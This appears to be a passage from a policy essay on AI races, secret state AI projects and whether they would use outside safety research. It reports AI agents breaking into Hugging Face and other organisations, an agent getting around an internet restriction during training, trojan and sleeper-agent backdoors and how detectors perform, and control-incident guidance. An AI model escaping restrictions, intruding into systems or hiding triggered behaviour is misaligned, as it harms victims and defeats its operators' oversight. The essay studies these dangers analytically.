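Armstrong and colleagues did not include safety research in their model. It is easy to add, although what follows is an extension and not one of their results. Suppose research reduces the capability that a developer gives up for each unit of safety to a fraction k of what it was. A team's score is now its capability minus k × s. Cutting corners gains the follower less speed than before, so it has to cut its safety by D/k rather than D to overtake. The leader can therefore afford

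s = D/(k × e) (or 1, if that is smaller)

In the example, halving how much safety slows a team gives 0.3/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.2, so the leader chooses full safety and the risk falls from 40% to zero. Cutting the slowdown by 40% would have been just enough. Halving it has the same effect as doubling every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that raising µ, which scales capability, reduces the risk in all three information cases, so the benefit doesn't depend on teams knowing one another's capabilities.

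The size of the benefit depends heavily on the lead, as these risks of disaster show (enmity is 0.5 throughout):

| Lead | Original cost of safety | Half the cost | A quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 96% | 92% | 84% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In an exact tie, safety research has no effect unless safety no longer puts a developer at any disadvantage. Of the model's results, this one comes closest to supporting the futility argument. Exact ties are unlikely, but the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so the case of a small lead matters here.

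The risk also depends on who uses the research. If only the leader in the original example uses it to halve how much safety slows its work, the leader can still maintain full safety. If only the follower benefits this way, it can keep more of its safety while overtaking, so it has more reason to try. The leader then has to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.4, and the risk rises from 40% to 60%. A secret project that led the race but ignored published methods could become more dangerous as its rivals adopted them.

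A race therefore doesn't make safety research futile in this model, though the exact percentages mean little, because nobody can measure a real developer's lead on the same scale as its safety. The model also assumes that every team knows how likely a disaster is. Real developers disagree about this, and the most optimistic one may go ahead when the others would have stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse". For this reason, research that shows developers how dangerous a system is could be valuable even if it didn't make safety easier to achieve.

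### When developers spend the gain on speed

In the extension above, no developer becomes more reckless when safety requires giving up less capability. The leader gives up as much capability as before and gets more safety for it, until it reaches full safety. But a developer might respond to a safety breakthrough by building a more powerful system that it had previously thought too risky.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explored this possibility in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains their model with a hypothetical case. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems do what people want and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems on the market are as risky as before. Each system is safer than an equally powerful one would have been before the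 breakthrough, but companies have used the improvement to build more powerful systems.

Economists call this risk compensation. Drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster, but usually not enough to lose the whole benefit. AI developers have a stronger reason to convert extra safety into extra performance because they have rivals, and in the model this can cancel the benefit entirely.

A safety improvement makes systems safer if companies are already operating near the limit of what they can build, because they can't easily turn the improvement into more performance. Companies that care little about safety are more likely to be near this limit. For companies that have been holding back for safety's sake, a small improvement may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement could even increase the total risk, but only under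 assumptions so restrictive that this is very unlikely in practice.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar effect in a race between two states. Each state gradually learns more about a technology and keeps deciding whether to use it now or wait. It can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version it understands better. Losing the race is bad for a state, but a disaster is worse.

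In one of their examples, where enmity is fairly low, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle into a more cautious pattern in which neither uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use only the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, although cutting it much further would make one less likely.

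In this model, higher enmity raises the danger but makes safety research more reliably useful. Bitter rivals are willing to use their most powerful technology even when it is quite dangerous, so making it safer does less to reduce their caution. The same probably applies to a crash programme run by a government terrified of losing. Its leaders would want the most powerful system they could get anyway, so a safety method they could easily add would mostly reduce the risk. Risk compensation is mainly a problem among developers who were being careful, so it is a poor reason to call safety research futile in a race.

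The two models also differ on whether a large lead is good for safety. In the 2013 model it always is, because a laggard who is too far behind cannot win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard has some chance of success whenever it tries. If enmity is high and the laggard has a usable system, it may gamble on that system, and the leader may then hurry to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. The risk can fall when such a laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. A laggard with no realistic chance would wait. A state that had stolen a rival's last model but could not build the next one would be an example of a dangerous laggard.

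### What rivals know about each other

The 2013 result that ignorance is safest seems to favour secret projects. It depends, however, on the team with the highest score winning every time. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. In their version, a state that is ahead by d after paying for its safety wins with probability

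1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.3, the leader wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. They suggest that m is low when a technology requires new ideas, because luck then matters more, and high when it improves on an existing design.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually larger, so a race in which capabilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own. The exception is a highly decisive race, as the 2013 model assumes. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous, apart from any effect of information.

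Better information might have prevented the race to build the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, while physicists including Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. A secret AI project by an intelligence agency could cause a similar mistake even if it was small or unsuccessful, since rivals who suspected it existed might overestimate its progress.

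### Whether developers can slow down together

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine whether a developer that slows down or stops can lead its rival to do the same, which the models above leave out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, and can pause or speed up again at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

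The simplest case is a constant risk h that applies whenever the frontier is ahead of safety:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays so well that both firms race.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, and the firms can settle into advancing no faster than safety research does.
- Between these values, both outcomes are stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to.

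Suppose α is 2, β is 1, h is 0.9 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The two thresholds are then 0.5 and 1, so either outcome is possible. If safety research speeds up to three quarters of the firms' top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer stable, because a firm that keeps pace with the research gives up less growth. The speed of safety research could therefore matter in a race, as well as the cost of applying it.

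However, if the risk starts at zero and grows as the firms get further ahead of safety research, racing can remain stable even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms do. The earlier result also assumes that the firms can tell how far safety research has progressed, which is hard if they disagree about whether a method works.

Secrecy makes slowing down harder. A firm that hides its newest models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, the firms can keep pace with safety research only if this delay is short enough. A company eventually has to release something to earn money, so outsiders learn roughly what it can do. An intelligence agency doesn't have to sell anything, so it might hide a system for years.

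In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that can stop only once and for good. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly, or think the other may never stop, both may continue until a disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. The paper opens with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

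*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a bleaker model, with a "suicide region" in which competition forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had raced, so the company may as well try to win. This reasoning is most convincing for a mid-ranked company, which would barely change the risk by dropping out. A leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, since its own system is the most dangerous one. In the Chicago model, a company that credibly commits to moving more slowly also leads its competitors to slow down.

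Experiments can show whether people behave like the players in these models, at least when the stakes are small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a risk of losing their winnings that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which were also influenced by participants' own early choices, their opponents' actions and a fear of falling behind. Participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everybody, and an executive or a general might behave differently.

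### One project or several

A government that took over the leading companies and merged them would end the race between them. The same formula can give a rough idea of whether this would make its project safer. The rival with the smallest D/e limits the leader's safety. Suppose an American company leads a domestic rival by 0.1, with an enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese rival by 0.3, with an enmity of 0.5. The domestic rival limits the company's safety level to 0.33. After a merger, only the Chinese rival is left, and the limit rises to 0.6.

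The benefit disappears if the merger frightens China enough. If Chinese enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the safety level falls back to 0.33. If combining the companies' chips and researchers also increases the lead over China to 0.45, the safety level is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone who favours a single project has to claim that removing domestic rivals and combining resources would increase safety more than alarming foreign rivals would reduce it. That claim is probably harder to defend if an intelligence agency is in charge, because few institutions alarm foreign governments more.

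In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought wrote that a single project would stop Western companies from racing one another but might intensify the race with China. They were unsure which effect was larger. They tentatively opposed centralisation, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands. A merger also leaves out developers in other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though most were presumably far behind the leaders.

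Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more favourable to public projects, because in their model a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed can make private competitors more cautious. A project that a government starts out of fear of losing would be unlikely to have this effect.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a stronger case against a national project in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that a race would be self-defeating if, as people who want the United States to race usually assume, superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments understand this. A rival that expected this advantage might attack before the project finished, and a hurried project would be more likely to lose control of its system. If the project succeeded, its leaders would have enough power to threaten democracy at home.

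They also disputed the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They called it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The values in the 2013 model give some idea of when this is right. Suppose that if both states wait, they have equal chances of eventually being first with a safe system. With an enmity of 0.5, waiting is then worth 0.75 to each state, the average of 1 for winning and 0.5 for losing. A state that races while the other waits gets 1 minus the risk of disaster, so it does better to wait only if that risk is above 25%. With an enmity of 1, the threshold is 50%.

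So states that disagree only about the risk can disagree about which dilemma they are in. A state whose rival is waiting also has less reason to rush, and could lower the risk by taking more time. This is a difficulty for Katzke and Futerman because it restores the temptation to build while the rival waits. They would reply that the rival would stop waiting once it noticed the project. The outcome then depends on whether the rival would notice, which is less likely if an intelligence agency runs the project in secret.

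In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, and that people overestimate what the country could gain. An agreement between states to hold back would still need a way to check that both sides were keeping it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reports that verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable, when one side may be able to win by breaking the agreement.

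### The threat of sabotage

States might also hold back because they expect their rivals to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions the proposal as one way to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

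Sabotaging rival AI projects is a much more natural role for intelligence agencies than building AI. The Stuxnet computer worm, which journalists have attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced them fairly quickly and went on enriching uranium. Saboteurs would probably have to attack an AI project repeatedly, and the victim might retaliate against the saboteurs' data centers or start a war.

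The threat of sabotage can also make a race less safe if it fails to stop the race. In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.3 and had a 40% risk of disaster. If sabotage halves that lead, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. Sabotage therefore helps only if it makes the leader give up, or if the threat works without anyone carrying it out.

Deterrence also requires states to see what their rivals are doing. A state would struggle to hide a large data center, but it could more easily hide a new training method inside an existing one. An intelligence explosion could be well under way before foreign analysts agreed that it had begun. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would have good reason to keep its project small, secret or underground. Its rivals might then attack on suspicion, or miss the most important project.

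### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading developers slowed parts of their work with competitors close behind. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

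OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for October because of problems in internal safety tests.

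Both companies paused without waiting for their rivals to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic race models, in which close competitors never slow down. The median leading AI model has stayed in front for only about seven weeks, so a company that pauses for even two weeks could lose a good part of its lead.

But both had already suffered public incidents, and another one could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers. A developer that would bear much of the cost of its own accidents has a reason to be careful even in a race, which is why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends making companies liable for them. The pauses are weaker evidence of what companies would do to prevent a disaster that had given no visible warning. The August pause was also short and covered only part of OpenAI's work. OpenAI began releasing its new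 flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run.

Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy is close to the 2013 rule, in which a developer can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

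In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Critics suspected that government intervention would mostly protect the leading companies from competition. The leaders' support is some evidence that they see the race as a trust dilemma, but they gave up very little by offering it. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, a few days into OpenAI's pause.

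An intelligence agency might have less reason to pause after a similar incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the matter quiet. If a secret project's agents broke into a company, the victim might never learn whose they were. If they misbehaved only on a classified network, there might be no victim to complain. The agency would also have no customers or shareholders to lose. Its managers and the few officials who knew about the project would decide whether to stop, and they would also be the people most worried about a foreign rival.

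## Whether a secret state project would use outside safety research

Premise 6 is that outsiders cannot influence a secret project. For a safety result to have any influence, it has to reach the people building the system, and they have to use it. The chance that both happen is the result's uptake:

uptake = chance that the result reaches the project × chance that the project then uses it

For example, if a result has a 90% chance of reaching an agency's engineers, and they would use a fifth of the results they see, its uptake is 18%.

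### The one-way flow

As in cryptography, an agency's engineers can read whatever outsiders publish, but outsiders learn almost nothing about the agency's own system. Premise 6 is therefore wrong about whether outside research can reach the agency, at least when that research is published. To learn methods that companies keep private, the agency has to hire or contract people who know them.

Outside safety research gives the agency a general method, which its engineers then have to fit to their own model. One example is a linear probe, which is used to look inside a model for signs of misbehaviour. Researchers run the model on examples of good and bad behaviour, record the numbers that one layer computes for each example, and find the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates good from bad. A paper can explain this procedure, but the weights it gives work only for the model in the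 paper. The agency's engineers would have to collect their own examples, calculate new weights and test the result.

Outsiders can't tell how well the probe would then work, because they haven't seen the model and a probe's accuracy can depend on how the model was trained. From 2020, IARPA funded the TrojAI programme to detect "trojans", hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes tests of linear probes on language models with trojans. A probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random example of trojan behaviour as more suspicious than a random clean example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training,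 but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

Other detectors were just as unpredictable. Four teams' detectors were perfect on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On a dozen models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Yet in the programme's similar comparison on earlier question-answering models, detectors' scores typically fell by less than 0.05. Anyone who knew only that earlier result would have been far too confident about the language models, and nobody outside a secret project could run the test that would correct the mistake.

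Secrecy also stops outsiders from pointing out errors. Diffie and Hellman could criticize the short key in DES because the cipher was public. If an agency's engineers misapplied a published probe, its inventors wouldn't know to correct them. Outside researchers also wouldn't know which problems the project had, so they might spend years on a fault that its model didn't have.

An agency could partly solve this by giving a few outside specialists security clearances. These specialists could adapt the methods and check the results, but they couldn't discuss the work with most of the colleagues who normally catch their mistakes.

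### Why an agency might use it or ignore it

An agency has no customers waiting for a new model, so if its leaders aren't too afraid of a foreign rival, it can spend longer on testing than a company can. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it.

Agencies already limit each employee to the information the job requires, record who looked at what, and assume that some insiders are disloyal. The same precautions help contain an AI agent that might act against its operators' wishes. Agencies also need reliable tools, because a model that invents an intercepted message could mislead a president, and an agent that attacks the wrong computer could expose an operation. Their engineers would therefore have practical reasons to use research on keeping a model honest with its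 operators and within its instructions.

An intelligence agency would want as few people as possible to review its system, and it would have few safety specialists, since most of them work for companies, universities and nonprofits. Some safety research could also conflict with its mission. An agency might train a model to break into networks and deceive foreign targets, while hoping the model never does the same to its operators. Much published safety research aims to stop models from doing these things to anyone, so the agency could not use some of it.

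Staff who noticed a danger might also keep quiet. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred US government employees from using official channels for dissent, and that retaliation has sometimes happened although most agencies forbid it. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped Pentagon investigators look into waste in Trailblazer, the agency's failed software project, and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, some of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped all ten the next year when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The charges were about his handling of documents and not his help to the investigators, but that distinction would probably do little to reassure an NSA engineer worried about a model.

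An agency is most likely to use research that makes its model more dependable for its operators, and much less likely to welcome research that implies it should stop the project or let outsiders inspect its work.

### Nuclear and biological precedents

In 1942, Teller feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This would happen if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air and keep the reaction going. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it impossible. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, then studied the question in more detail by comparing how fast fusion would release energy with how fast the hot gas would radiate it away. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the fusion, the gas lost energy faster than it gained it, so the reaction would die out.

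Published science reached this secret project mostly through the people it hired. In a 1934 paper, Bethe had helped work out how fast electrons lose energy as radiation. The physicists used this knowledge to examine a risk that a hurried project could easily have dismissed.

But they checked their own work, and the written version of the calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. They also found the risk low enough to continue. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, but he never had to make that decision. Hastings-Woodhouse sees the test as a case where the project accepted a small risk that it might have refused if it had not believed it was in a race.

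The same laboratory got a later calculation badly wrong. In 1954 its physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute very little. It contributed a great deal, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Outside physicists had no chance to check the calculation, though they might not have caught the mistake. Both kinds of calculation would be harder for an AI project, since nobody has equations for a model's behaviour as reliable as those for nuclear reactions.

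Two scientists at Los Alamos died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core. In August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around it by hand, to reflect neutrons back into it, when he dropped a brick onto it. This started a chain reaction, and he died of radiation sickness within a month. The laboratory then required at least two people and two radiation monitors for such experiments, and began to discuss remote controls. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was lowering half of a beryllium shell over the core. He had removed the usual spacers and was using only a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing these experiments by hand.

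Both men were among the world's experts on the danger, so no outside researcher could have told them anything important about it. Their deaths are evidence that people in a secret project can know about a precaution and not take it. The war is only a partial excuse, because Japan had announced its surrender six days before Daghlian's accident. The deaths are weaker evidence that secrecy was to blame, because scientists in open laboratories take foolish risks too. The laboratory did learn from its accidents, but only after the second one.

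Coded locks on nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to an AI safety method. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with a single American soldier standing guard. US weapons laboratories developed locks that kept a bomb from working until someone entered a code. Many officers disliked them, because a lock might jam or the code might not arrive during a war. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, but other forces took much longer to accept them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that the code couldn't delay a launch. The air force denied this. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force kept nuclear bombs that its crews could arm with a key like one for a bicycle lock.

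The government's own laboratories had invented the locks, so the method did not have to reach the weapons programme from outside. The military still took years to use them, and in Europe it took an order from the president. The officers reasonably worried that a locked weapon might not work in a war, which would make it a poor deterrent. An intelligence agency might similarly reject a safeguard that could stop its model in the middle of an operation. But the locks protected weapons from unauthorised people, and an agency might be keener on a method that stopped the weapon itself from doing something unexpected.

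In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the equipment without replacing it. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took hospital records. Some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and in 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had helped by hiding tissue samples and notes from the authorities.

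The laboratory had a filter, so its staff understood the danger. Secrecy did more harm after the accident, because doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened and other laboratories could learn nothing from it for more than a decade. The case may exaggerate how much an AI project would hide, because the Soviet Union was violating a treaty it had signed banning biological weapons. An agency developing AI would probably not be breaking a treaty, though it would still have reasons to hide its work from rivals and critics.

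### What agencies fund and publish now

Agencies publish a lot about AI security, but security only partly overlaps with making AI do what its operators intend. Security protects a model from outsiders who might steal it, tamper with it or trick it. A model that no outsider has tampered with can still pursue the wrong goal, so an agency could protect its system perfectly from China and yet be unable to trust it.

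TrojAI began as a security programme, and IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) gives its aim as defending AI systems from "intentional, malicious attacks". Its teams developed two main ways to find a trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. The other works backwards to find the trigger, and was arguably more successful but needs far more computing power.

The programme's researchers also found "natural" trojans that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass, for example, may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker could exploit this, but it is also an ordinary fault in what the model has learned. Reese and colleagues concluded that some methods from the programme, which did security research for the intelligence agencies, could also help to find and fix safety flaws.

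TrojAI is also the best public example of research moving in both directions. It released its test data to researchers around the world and ran a public leaderboard, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more outside involvement. Their report cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper on deceptive models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. One of the programme's teams entered a public competition to make hidden triggers in an image model recognisable to people, and its method came second on average. The method produced pictures from which 92% of survey participants recognised a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but it failed almost completely on some other triggers, such as the texture of elephant skin.

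So an intelligence research body has read and used outside safety research. But TrojAI did not solve its own problem, since nobody can yet remove a trojan and be sure that it is gone. The programme also did not cover language models with more than seven billion weights, and the leading models are much larger. It isn't publicly known whether any agency uses the detectors on its own models.

The NSA's AI Security Center has moved in the same direction. The NSA described it as part of the agency's cybersecurity mission, meant to defend the nation's AI. The center's first guidance, announced by NSA (2024), was for organisations using AI systems built by others, and NSA (2025) announced advice on protecting training data. In May 2026 the NSA and its partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*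 reports that this guidance lists agents acting in unexpected ways as one of five main kinds of risk.

In October 2026 the center published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents, together with the government's standards institute, NIST, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The center had by then become the Super Intelligence Security Center, because the president had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The AI is the source of such an incident, rather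 than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

The agencies don't count it as a control incident when an attacker tricks an agent or plants a trojan in it, because they treat the resulting behaviour as instructed. The definition therefore separates the danger TrojAI studied from the danger that a model will misbehave by itself. An NSA center has now endorsed advice on both dangers.

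Much of the advice would be familiar to outside safety researchers. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, to restrict how agents communicate with one another, and to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights. They also advise developers to use independent outside auditors and, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports, to start or resume a training run only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. These measures contain a model that misbehaves but don't address the harder problem of training a model that wouldn't try to misbehave.

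It is also unclear whether the NSA would follow this advice in a secret project of its own. NSA (2026) calls the guidance particularly important for people who protect national security systems, so the agency evidently thinks it applies inside government too. But a secret project tries to keep out people like outside auditors. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance also asks companies to report control incidents and near-misses to the NSA's center and NIST, and to inform the public where appropriate. This reinforces the one-way flow, because if companies cooperate, the NSA will learn about faults in many models, while an incident on its own classified network would probably stay secret.

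Britain spends more openly on the harder problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In July 2025 its government launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for this research. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project. The fund then closed to applications, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

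The AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, has about £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its US equivalent, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October. The institute is part of the science department, so its budget is evidence of what a state will fund but provides little evidence about GCHQ. Still, it works with outside researchers and has helped Britain's intelligence agencies get access to Mythos, so its staff are well placed to tell those agencies which safety results matter.

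### A safer state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a project that brings AGI development under direct US government control. Together they would make it harder for the project's leaders to ignore safety research.

| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities quickly and protect staff who disagree |
| Pause protocols | Let staff or leaders stop training, and require evidence before it resumes |
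| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to approve or block major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the risk |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that states are keeping an agreement to limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work |

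Technical staff would report at regular intervals. They would also report whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The NSA ran CRITIC's message network in 1979, so an intelligence agency already knows how to do this part of a safer project.

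She recommends handling dissent through a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. This would help someone in Drake's position, but colleagues on a small secret team could probably guess who had complained.

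Any technician who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. At certain checkpoints, such as before staff start using a new model for research, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

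The requirement to write a safety case matters most to whether the project would use outside research. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project would probably have to pause. A project that kept to this rule would badly need outside research, since it couldn't continue without better methods. But officials who had created the project to beat China would be tempted to weaken the rule as soon as it delayed them.

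The board would also bring in outside knowledge. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent organisations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. She contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. Other scientists on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan, but the petition probably never reached President Truman.

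Some of these features conflict with secrecy. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board its power, and each new auditor or board member is another person who could leak. Still, secret work can have independent oversight. An independent board of experts has inspected US nuclear weapons facilities since about 1989. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but doesn't have to accept them. A board like this would be much harder to accept for an intelligence agency that wanted to hide its project even from most of the government than for an openly announced national project.

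Barnett and Scher (2025) oppose any such project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Porter compared with the NSA. In their view, a US national project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, overcome technical limits and avoid building a system with the wrong goals. It would then have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage without letting anyone use the system to seize power at home.

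If the project had an 80% chance of meeting each of these seven challenges, and the challenges were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be 0.8^7, or about 21%. Barnett and Scher don't do this calculation, and the result is probably too pessimistic because a competent project would be likelier to succeed at several of them together. But it illustrates why good safety features might not be enough. For example, a board of experts could do little to stop China from attacking a project it saw as a threat.

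Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both in a national project and in a world where private companies continue with little regulation. They think a national project would be better at preventing misuse but would carry higher risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and even if they are right, a national project wouldn't necessarily use less safety research than companies do. They list its ability to impose safeguards centrally as an advantage. Their deeper worry is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so a project could use every published method and still fail. They would prefer an international halt, but they also ask which safety research should be ready for a national project to give its AI systems once those systems can do research. This suggests they think outsiders could still prepare something useful.

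## The expected value of safety research if an agency is first

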